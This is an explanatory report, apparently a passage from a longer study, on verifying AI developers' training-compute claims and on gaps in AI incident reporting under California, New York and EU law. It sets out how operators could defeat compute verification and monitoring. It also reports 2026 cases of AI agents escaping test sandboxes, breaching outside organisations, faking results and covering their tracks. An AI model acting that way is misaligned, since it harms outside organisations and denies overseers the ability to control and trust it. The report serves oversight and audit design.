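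Showing that a developer did pass the threshold is much harder, because the bill doesn't show what the chips were used for. The developer might have used them for one big training run, for hundreds of small experiments, or to answer customers' questions. Even if they were all used for one run, the auditor still has to estimate utilisation. In the earlier example, the developer used 12.6 million chip-hours to train a model with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it claims 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the hardware estimate falls to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it can halve its reported token count to match. This false account is consistent with the bill, and 20% is within the normal range.

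An auditor would catch a bigger lie by checking the bill. To report only 10²⁴ FLOP from the same 12.6 million chip-hours, the developer would have to claim utilisation of about 2% or explain what the chips were doing for most of that time.

Cloud providers often have more detailed data that could narrow the range. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that many already recorded how busy the chips were and how much data passed between them, to keep their services running well. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to the outside world, so it should look different from a service that answers users' questions. In one research dataset, software could distinguish different kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy. However, the researchers had mostly run standardised programs themselves,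 and nobody was trying to disguise them. Real developers would use more varied programs, and a dishonest one could alter its program to look like something else, though this would probably slow it down.

The developer could also split a run between several cloud providers, so that each bill shows too little computing to cause concern. The auditor needs bills from every provider, but she can't be sure the developer has named them all.

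The auditor should get each bill directly from the cloud provider, just as financial auditors confirm balances directly with banks. This may be difficult for the EU, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest considering a voluntary scheme in which developers request the data from their cloud providers and use it to show that they comply. The evidence would be stronger if the provider sent the records straight to the regulator.

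All of this assumes that the cloud provider is a separate company. Meta mostly uses its own data centres, so there is no outside bill to check Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours against. When one company both rents out computing and develops AI models, as Google does, its internal bill is another of the developer's own records, like the statements from Wirecard Bank.

Partnerships between separate companies can weaken the evidence too. Heim and colleagues mention OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. A cloud provider that has invested in a developer, or depends on it for a large share of its sales, has some reason to help it avoid regulation. Falsifying bills would still be a serious risk for the provider, because they also feed into its own accounts, which a financial auditor examines. If a developer runs its own data centres, an auditor checking its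 compute estimate has to get outside records from another source, such as the company that sold it the chips.

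## Training compute: measuring it independently

The checks in the last section all rely on numbers from the developer or its cloud provider. A developer that runs its own data centre and falsifies its records consistently could pass most of them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure training compute without trusting the developer. Many have in mind a treaty under which the United States and China would check each other's AI projects. The party doing the checking, which they call the verifier, could be a rival government, a treaty body or an ordinary regulator. In the hardest case, the verifier has to assume the data centre's operator is cheating, and the operator has to assume the verifier is spying.

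In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split the verifier's task into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that there is no undeclared work.

### Estimating compute from electricity use

Chips use more power when they are calculating, so a verifier can roughly estimate how many operations they carried out from their electricity use, without seeing the developer's program or data. The verifier first runs jobs of known size to learn how much energy each operation takes. Suppose two chips use 4 joules above their idle level for every trillion operations. If a later job uses 2 million joules above idle, it carried out about 500,000 trillion operations, or 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

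In 2026, a researcher tested this on two V100s, an old Nvidia chip that companies once used to train leading models. The test jobs imitated the training of a language model but used random tokens instead of text. The researcher ran 88 configurations, with models of different sizes and shapes, ten times each. Software counted the operations in each job to get the true totals. The researcher calibrated the estimator on a random two thirds of the configurations, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 different splits.

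The first version of the estimator combined power readings with measurements of how busy the chips' memory was and how much data passed between the chips. Its median error was 15.1%. Using power alone cut this to 12.9%, which is encouraging because power meters are easier to install than devices that read data links. A small neural network that used all three readings had the lowest median error, 10.4%.

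The researcher then designed jobs to fool the estimator. The strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst configuration the estimate was 41% too low. With an error that large, a model trained with 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would appear to have used 9.4 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold, but a run several times larger than the threshold would still be caught. However, 41% is only the worst error that one researcher found while attacking their own estimator, and a government that wanted to cheat could probably cause a larger one.

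There is also a big gap between this test and a real data centre:

- A large training run uses tens of thousands of newer chips for weeks or months, and some of them fail along the way.
- The energy used per operation depends on the chip and on the number format. All the test jobs used 16-bit numbers and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time.
- The power readings came from sensors on the chips, through software on the same machine. A verifier that distrusts the operator would need its own meters.
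- The verifier would have to calibrate the estimator on jobs like the developer's own, which the developer may not want to show it.

Measuring more chips for longer should average out random errors, but it would not correct a wrong assumption about the energy per operation. The researcher's earlier test, on a small hobbyist computer, had an average error of only 4.5%, so accuracy may not carry over from one machine to another. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected it to be difficult to tell what chips were doing from their power use if a government was trying to hide it. They thought it might be feasible if the operator gave the verifier temporary access to its code.

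### Re-running random pieces of the work

A verifier can get stronger evidence by repeating some of the work itself. It can't repeat a whole training run, which would cost as much as the original, but it can repeat pieces chosen at random. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how two rival governments might do this:

1. A device called a network tap copies the data passing in and out of a group of AI chips. It turns the data into fingerprints with a hash function, like those that protected the vaccine log, and only the fingerprints go to the verifier.
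2. The operator keeps the data and a list saying what each stretch of it was.
3. The verifier later picks some of the fingerprints at random.
4. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre. These computers check that the data produce the same fingerprints.
5. They repeat the computation that the operator says took place and compare the results.
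6. If everything matches, they tell the verifier only that the piece passed.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone made it. The network tap addresses this weakness because an operator that records a fictitious training run would also have to produce the traffic the run would have caused.

Cankaya's worked example follows a single request to a model already in use. For training, the piece to check would be the steps between two saved copies of the model. The verifier would use its computers to train the first copy on the same data and check whether the result matched the second.

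The verifier can re-run much less of the training if the run is divided into smaller pieces. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the developer saves the model every 100 steps, which gives 1,000 pieces. To have a 95% chance of finding a false piece when 1% are false, the verifier has to re-run more than a quarter of them. If the developer saves the model at every step, the verifier has to re-run only about 300 steps, or 0.3% of the work, for the same chance. But saving every step takes a lot of storage. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, puts each copy of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies would take up 81 million gigabytes. The developer could instead save fewer copies and regenerate the ones in between when the verifier asks for them, as long as it can repeat its own work exactly.

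Training is also harder to tap than ordinary use. When a model answers questions, a few hundred chips can work as a self-contained group, with little more than text passing in and out. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Cankaya says the verifier would have to either treat the whole training cluster as one group or tap the fast links inside it, which would be expensive and might be practical only for random samples of the traffic.

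### When the same calculation gives different results

An operator that can't produce data matching a fingerprint has failed the check. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers.

A computer that keeps three significant figures can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but different types of chip add in different orders, and so can identical chips that divide up the work differently. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so small differences can grow.

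The verifier could accept results that are close enough, but an operator might then hide something within the tolerance. Cankaya prefers exact matches. The operator would record the type of chip, the software versions, how it split the work between chips and how much it processed at once. It would also have to avoid calculations whose order depends on which part finishes first. The verifier could then reproduce the original order of additions, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, but only for running the model, not training it, and with software not optimised for speed.

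Chips also make occasional errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A verifier that treated every mismatch as cheating would accuse honest operators, but dishonest operators could also blame chip errors to avoid being caught. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how they will investigate mismatches, but leaves the procedure for others to design.

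### Protecting the operator's secrets

A re-run needs the model, the training data and the code, all of which a rival government would want to steal. In Cankaya's design, they never leave the operator's data centre, even in encrypted form.

The sealed room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. This is because the operator won't trust the verifier's computers with its secrets, and the verifier doesn't trust the operator's to report accurately. Every set gets the same data, and no result leaves the room unless they all agree. A splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier's equipment sends out. The operator also receives and retransmits each outgoing message to remove anything hidden in its timing or in the light signal.

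The verifier's computer could still leak a little information by deliberately giving a wrong verdict whenever some secret fact about the model was true, since the disagreement would reveal that fact. Each such fault reveals one yes-or-no answer, so Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

This arrangement is elaborate, but the obvious alternative, a chip that both sides trust, may be harder to build. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Nobody has built Cankaya's full system. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks experts to point out errors.

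### What a zero-knowledge proof would add

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. An operator could use one to prove that a training step started from the recorded model and data and produced the recorded result, while keeping all three secret. The verifier would check the proof on its own computer, so the two sides wouldn't need the sealed room.

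The main obstacle has been cost. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training itself. In their own 2026 design, the operator records fingerprints throughout training, and the verifier later picks a few steps for it to prove. Even for those steps, the proof checks only a random sample of the numbers. They estimated the cost for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B:

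| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Slowdown measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
| Fingerprinting results during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate that assumes better software |
| Proving one full step | $14,000, or about 7 hours on 1,024 chips | Estimate |
| A mix of about 10,600 challenges, ten of them full steps | $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget | Estimate |

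The first two items together slow training by about 2 to 10%. This excludes a further slowdown for developers that split each layer of the model across the chips in a server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to avoid that slowdown by writing new software.

For each large calculation, the proof checks 4,605 results. If 1% of the results are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is 63%. Missing such rare errors matters little for checking total compute, because a developer that wanted to hide a lot of computing would have to use a bigger model, more data or more steps than it declared. Each proof also adds the step's operations to a running total and confirms that the total is still below the declared limit.

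The proof still depends on equipment in the data centre. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that without an independent record of the network traffic, an operator could invent consistent fingerprints for work that never happened. A device on the network would also count the exchanges between servers, and this count should match the declared number of steps.

The word "possible" in the paper's title is optimistic, because nobody has produced a proof of this kind for the backward pass of a full language model using the chips' own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and say they would have to redesign the method if it failed. They list 13 open problems and estimate that a usable prototype would take about 36 months if work on all of them goes well. Their design covers only the main training run of a model that uses all its parameters for every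 token. It doesn't yet cover models that use only some of their parameters for each token, training spread over several data centres, or the later training that teaches models to reason, which now takes a lot of computing.

### Looking for undeclared runs

A developer could let the verifier check every training run it declares while carrying out another in secret. Compute accounting is a way to look for such hidden runs. In Scher and Thiergart's description, the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. This is a balance test, like the one used for plutonium in a nuclear plant.

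Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100 chips. In a 30-day month, they provide 14.4 million chip-hours:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Total capacity | 14.4 |
| Declared training, checked by re-running samples | −6.0 |
| Answering customers' questions, checked the same way | −5.4 |
| Idle or under repair, checked with power meters | −1.8 |
| Unaccounted for | 1.2 |

To pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a secret run would need at least 1.4 million chip-hours using 8-bit numbers at full speed, or about 2.3 million at a more realistic 60% utilisation. The 1.2 million unaccounted-for hours aren't enough, but they would be if the same amount went missing the next month, bringing the total to 2.4 million. The verifier has to keep a running total of missing hours across months.

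Recomputation makes the balance less reliable, because recalculating all the intermediate results adds a third to the chips' work. Suppose the operator says it did this in the declared training run, which took 6 million chip-hours. If it really kept the results in memory, the run needed only about 4.5 million, and 1.5 million were free for something else. Together with the 1.2 million already missing, that is enough for a secret run in a single month. Repeating a piece of the training wouldn't expose this, because recomputation changes how long the work takes but not the result. The verifier would have to know how fast the program could have run on those chips. Baker and colleagues discuss accounting for duplicated operations, and they say that predicting a program's best possible utilisation and power use still needs research.

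The balance also covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. If the operator had another 1,000 H100s in a warehouse, the known data centre's books would still balance. Those chips would provide 720,000 chip-hours a month, enough to pass the threshold in a little over three months at 60% utilisation.

Scher and Thiergart think verifiers should track chips from the factory instead of hunting for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so there are few places to watch. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. This works less well for chips sold before the tracking began, or smuggled since. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, so inspectors may have to watch even quite small data centres.

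The verifier can also reduce how much of the balance it has to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but it couldn't be used efficiently in a large training run. If the operator says some chips are idle, the verifier could fill their memory with random data, leaving no room for a model, and then ask for parts of the data back. Cankaya describes the experiments on this method as early-stage.

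### Checking the customer instead of the chips

Cloud providers can also look for undeclared training runs by checking who their customers are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model. The cloud provider would confirm this notification before renting the developer a large amount of computing power. The Board compares this to the identity checks banks have to make to prevent money laundering.

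Customer checks and compute accounting cover different parts of the problem:

| | Customer checks | Compute accounting |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | Who is renting a lot of computing | What known chips were doing |
| When it can act | Before training | Mostly during or after training |
| What it needs | Honest cloud providers | Access to data centres and their records |
| What it can miss | Developers with their own chips, customers that split an order or rent abroad | Chips missing from the inventory |

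A customer check gives a regulator a list of large chip users. Like a cloud bill, it can't show what a developer used the chips for, but the regulator can ask any user on the list that hasn't declared a training run.

### What a verifier could use now

Governments could start using the simplest methods now. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could visit data centres and count chips as soon as operators let them in, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers customer checks technically feasible. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, since a large secret training run needs people to carry it out. Both have worked in other fields, but their value depends on how many employees know about the run and how loyal they are.

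A regulator with legal power over a developer could also use a simple form of re-running without any of the treaty equipment. It could pick two saved copies of a model at random and have its staff watch the developer repeat the training steps between them. That would be good evidence about the declared run, though it wouldn't rule out a second, undeclared one.

Chips with built-in verification aren't ready for use against an operator determined to cheat, and neither are power estimates, tapped training clusters, zero-knowledge proofs or full compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip. Together, these processors could certify that a model took less than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number.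 Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work but concede that early ones might have to compromise on security.

Experts disagree widely about how long such hardware would take. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who are promoting an alternative, expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. Cankaya thinks researchers should mostly give up on chips that rival states would both trust, because a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Two of Petrie's co-authors reviewed the board's brief, and Baker and Scher took part in the discussion behind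 it, so it isn't an independent judgement of these proposals.

Supporters of these methods argue that none of them has to be perfect. An operator that cheats has to get past every check every time, while the verifier has to catch it only once, so several imperfect checks could make cheating too risky. This is a good argument if the checks fail for different reasons. It is weaker if an operator can build a copy of the equipment and practise until its method works, which Cankaya acknowledges, or if it can pass off a failed check as a hardware fault.

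Cankaya also doubts that verifying total compute is enough, because the total shows little about how a developer trained a model or what people use it for. In GAO's terms, an accurate total may not be applicable to the question governments most want to answer.

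## AI incident counts and the incidents no one reported

An inspector who distrusts a developer's compute figure can count its chips, which limit how much computing it could have done. Nothing comparable limits how many AI safety incidents it could have had. If a developer reports three incidents in a year, an auditor can't tell from its size or electricity bill whether the true number was three or 300.

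The main risk is that developers leave incidents out, for reasons that include bad publicity and lawsuits. They have little reason to invent them. To find omissions, an auditor would normally start with the source records and check that the report counts each event in them. This works at a clinic because every row in the register is a vaccination. An AI developer's source records are mostly transcripts, each the stored record of one run by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself), with its actions and, if the developer kept it, its reasoning. Nobody has labelled which transcripts contain incidents, so the auditor would have to recognise an incident as she read. If one transcript in 10,000 contains one, she would have to read about 30,000 at random for a 95% chance that they include an incident.

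### Four ways to lose an incident

An incident can go missing from the official count because nobody detects it, because staff see it but don't recognise it as an incident, because it falls outside the legal definition, or because the developer doesn't report it. Suppose a developer's agents seriously break their instructions 200 times in a year:

| Step | Incidents left | Lost at this step | Where an auditor could look for the lost ones |
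|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke their instructions | 200 | | |
| A person or a monitoring program noticed | 80 | 120 | Unlabelled transcripts, network logs, complaints from outsiders |
| Staff treated it as an incident | 40 | 40 | Closed alerts and bug reports |
| It met the legal definition | 5 | 35 | The developer's incident log |
| The developer reported it | 4 | 1 | The incident log, compared with the reports |

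An auditor who compared the four reports with the developer's incident log would find the one incident that the developer illegally left out. She could truthfully write that the developer reported 80% of the incidents it had to report, even though the regulator heard about only 2% of the original 200.

The developer may have failed to report the other 195 without meaning to hide them. Its monitoring software may not have been set up to detect an agent that borrowed a password. An engineer who finds that an agent has reached the internet may fix the network setting and close the case as a bug. Staff can also underrate a warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026 when they let a test continue after an alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The 35 incidents outside the definition are missing because lawmakers chose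 not to ask for them.

Penalties for failing to report mostly affect whether developers report the incidents they know about, and could discourage them from looking for others. A developer that doesn't search its transcripts will find fewer incidents to report and be less likely to break the reporting rules.

Investigators with inside access can find many more incidents than companies announce. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, after four developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping from test environments, faking results or covering their tracks. The Decoder says the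 incidents were spread across all the major AI companies. Two months later, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because METR also counted behavior other than escapes, such as faking results. But as KQED points out, the other developers' silence doesn't show that they had no incidents.

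### What California counts as an incident

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, developers above the law's compute threshold must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
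2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

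This list is narrow. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft wouldn't have to be reported unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

The list also left out the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED attributes this partly to SB 53 excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is doubtful, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The state could still have been right, because deception counts as an incident only if it also demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.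 The developer judges this first, since the state usually won't know about an incident unless the developer reports it.

OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, and in August it publicly asked California to strengthen the law (Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts that summer, none of which triggered SB 53 either.

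### Deadlines, penalties and access to the logs

New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027. It shares some key definitions with California's law but gives developers much less time, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* details the Act's reporting rules. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act establishes the duty to report serious incidents.

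| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after it determines, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
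| Power to see the logs | None stated in the act | None stated in the reporting rules | The Commission can demand information and evaluate models |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell the appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York's wording is stricter about when the reporting period starts. The 72 hours also run from the moment a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal decision. But neither state's reporting period starts before anyone notices the incident, so a developer that finds a breach after a year can still report it on time.

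In both states, any developer above the compute threshold must report incidents, but the fines apply only to "large" developers, which California defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but SB 53 doesn't let it demand the transcripts behind them or search for unreported incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. He has announced an investigation into the OpenAI incident, and The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. Such investigations can produce documents, but usually only after someone suspects an incident, so they are a poor way to find the 120 that nobody noticed.

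New York's regulator may end up with more access. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's power to make and enforce rules as broad, so it might require developers to keep certain logs and show them to the state. The EU already has the strongest formal powers. The Commission can demand information, which could include an incident log, without waiting for a developer to report something first.

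California has two partial substitutes for inspection. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, although the office isn't obliged to review their reports. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Employees can therefore report incidents their managers hid, but not ones that nobody at the company noticed.

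The public will learn little from these reports. They are exempt from both states' public records laws, and each state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If California's first summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether developers complied but had no incidents that met the law's narrow definition, or ignored the law.

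### Does EU law reach models that stay inside the company?

Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. The Next Web reports that the EU's duty to report incidents begins only when a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face incident was mainly caused by an internal research model that it never placed on the market. If The Next Web is right, OpenAI wouldn't have had to report that model's actions to the AI Office, even if they had harmed a European company.

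The answer is less clear when several models take part. OpenAI also named GPT-5.6 Sol in its account and distinguished it from the more capable "pre-release" model. If a developer already sells one of the models in the EU, the duty applies to that model and could reasonably be read to cover what the model does in the developer's own tests. The developer could reply that the released model played only a minor part. To settle this, the AI Office would need transcripts showing which model did what.

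A gap for internal models fits the AI Act's general approach of regulating products that companies sell, and it spares developers from reporting every odd result in the laboratory. But it makes less sense for agents that can reach the internet, because they can harm outsiders before anyone has bought the model. The Act's compute notification can also come before release, during training, so the AI Office may know that an internal model exists without being told what it has done.

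California's law covers internal models. The state's form includes a question about whether each incident was associated with internal use, and large developers must, by default every three months, send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California therefore imposes a wider duty than the EU for incidents inside the company, although the EU has stronger powers of inspection.

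### How OSHA audited injury logs

US regulators have had the same trouble with workplace injuries for decades. Covered employers must log each work-related injury that needs more than first aid or leads to lost work time, restricted duties, a transfer or loss of consciousness. When GAO reviewed the system in 2009, the workplace safety regulator OSHA was collecting summaries of these logs from about 80,000 high-hazard worksites a year and auditing a small sample of sites.

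The OSHA inspector drew a random sample of the site's workers and checked their medical records, compensation claims, accident reports and absence records. If a file showed that a doctor had stitched a worker's hand and the site's injury log had no entry for it, the inspector had found an omission. The design was sensible because it started with workers instead of log entries. A consulting firm that analysed three years of these audits estimated that the logs were over 90% accurate, and OSHA cited this figure to defend its use of the data.

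But the employer supplied all of these records, so the 90% shows mainly that they agreed with each other. GAO concluded that the audits were inadequate for several reasons:

- **Interviews were optional.** Inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of 753 audits, and in 72% of those they spoke to fewer workers than the procedure recommended.
- **The audits came about two years late.** An inspector might not ask about an injury from January 2007 until the summer or autumn of 2009. By then many workers had left, and others had forgotten.
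- **OSHA's list of industries was out of date.** It hadn't changed since 2002, so auditors could never select worksites in eight high-hazard industries, including amusement parks and industrial laundries.

GAO also surveyed doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat injured workers. Two thirds had seen workers who feared punishment for reporting an injury. More than a third said a company official or a worker had asked them to treat an injury inadequately to keep it off the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one would certify that first aid was enough.

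The manager's trick is especially hard to catch because it puts the injury outside the legal definition. The treatment is listed as first aid in the medical record and the employer correctly leaves the injury out of the log, so an inspector who compares the two finds that they agree. An AI developer could do something similar by labelling a risky run an "evaluation", or by recording that an agent's deception didn't materially increase the risk.

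The survey shows that pressure was common but doesn't measure how many injuries went unrecorded because of it. GAO couldn't check this because it had no access to private employers' records. In an earlier review, based on work in 1987 and 1988, GAO reported that about a quarter of employers in two studies had recorded too few injuries, but it cautioned that none of the studies it examined gave a reliable national estimate.

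OSHA accepted GAO's recommendations in 2009, including mandatory interviews, so its later audits may have been better. To avoid the earlier faults, an auditor of AI incidents should pick the transcripts herself, interview engineers while they still remember the run, and include internal research projects in the list she samples from.

She should also look for records that the developer doesn't control. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs a separate injury survey, planned to support research using emergency department data, which comes from hospitals rather than employers. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is the security logs of organisations that the agents broke into. Those logs wouldn't help with an agent that faked its test results and never left the developer's network.

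### Estimating the incidents on neither list

The overlap between two separately compiled lists of incidents gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists count fish the same way, by marking and releasing some and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Leslie Boden and Al Ozonoff applied the method to workplace injuries in a 2008 study that GAO cites as evidence that the official survey may undercount injuries.

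Suppose list A has 40 incidents, list B has 30, and 12 are on both. There are 58 known incidents in all (40 + 30 − 12). List A contains 12 of the 30 incidents on list B, or 40%. If A also contains 40% of all the incidents that occurred, then its 40 incidents are 40% of the total, which must be 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

About 42 incidents are on neither list. The estimate is imprecise because the overlap between the lists is small. The usual 95% confidence interval for the total number of incidents runs from about 65 to 130.

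The calculation works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Lists of AI incidents often fail this condition, because their compilers read the same news. Suppose 100 incidents occurred, but journalists covered only 50 of them, and both lists come entirely from news stories. If list A has 40 of the 50 and list B has 30, about 24 will be on both. The estimate is then:

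40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

This is a good estimate of how many incidents reached the news, but it misses the 50 that did not. An auditor who looked only at the large overlap might think the lists were nearly complete.

Other faults push the estimate up. If the compilers describe incidents differently and the auditor fails to match four of the 12 shared ones, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 150. The estimate also rises if the lists specialise, for example with one mostly covering attacks on outside organisations and the other mostly failures inside the developer. The lists also need to use the same definition and cover the same period, or incidents will be missing from one of them for reasons unrelated to how well its compiler searched.

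The best pair of lists would come from sources that learn about incidents in different ways, such as a developer's incident log and reports from organisations that its agents had attacked. California's Office of Emergency Services could compare the reports it receives from developers with those from the public, provided the public isn't simply forwarding news stories. Outside researchers couldn't make this comparison using the state's annual summaries, because they can't match incidents in anonymised totals. Even a good pair of lists provides no information about incidents that had no chance of appearing on either, such as those in transcripts nobody searched.

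### How the 2026 cases came to light

Several incidents in 2026 became public months after they happened. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's system gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the company didn't find out until August and told the government in September. Google confirmed an incident only after the press reported it. According to Mission Local, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company hadn't disclosed.

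In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about two months to detect the access, then more time to tell the government. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, and a stricter deadline could shorten the second. Under either US state's rules, only the second delay would count against the developer, assuming the incident met the definition at all.

The Google case and the German website are more worrying for an auditor because they didn't become public through the developer's own announcements. At the time of the press reports, a list of voluntary disclosures would have missed both. The companies weren't necessarily hiding them, since a developer may be investigating an incident, or telling the victim privately, when a journalist hears about it.

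Most of the known cases also involved outside organisations, which have their own logs and their own reasons to complain. The public record therefore probably underrepresents incidents that stay inside a company, such as an agent deleting a colleague's files or faking a safety test, because anyone harmed is unlikely to contact a reporter.

The delays in these cases are also not a reliable guide to the typical delay, because the calculation leaves out April incidents that are still hidden, and their delays grow every day.

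### More incidents or better searching?

Suppose a developer's AI agents cause ten incidents a month in both 2025 and 2026. The developer detects 20% of them in 2025 and, after installing better monitoring, 60% in 2026. Its monthly count rises from two to six, so a reader who sees only the counts would think the agents had become three times as dangerous.

Trends in incident counts also depend on which date is used for each incident. Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 covered breaches from as early as April, so a chart based on disclosure dates would show them all in July. A chart based on when the incidents occurred would spread them out, but it would always undercount the last few months, because developers wouldn't yet have found everything that happened in them. Disclosures also come in clusters. Anthropic and Meta announced theirs days after OpenAI's. The news may have prompted them to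 search their own records, or they may have already known about the incidents and found it easier to disclose them after OpenAI had.

A developer's incident count can rise from 2025 to 2026 because incidents became more common or because the developer got better at finding them. One way to tell which is to run the 2026 monitoring software on transcripts saved from 2025. If the software finds incidents just as often in the old transcripts as in the new ones, the rise in the count came from better searching. This test requires the developer to have kept the old transcripts.

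It could also measure its detection rate by planting staged incidents among the real transcripts. If the monitoring finds 10 of 50 staged incidents in 2025 and 30 of 50 in 2026, its detection rate has risen from 20% to 60%. Dividing the number of real incidents found each month, two in 2025 and six in 2026, by these rates gives an estimate of ten a month in both years. The estimate will be too low if staged incidents are easier to spot than real ones, which is likely when an agent is trying to hide what it did.

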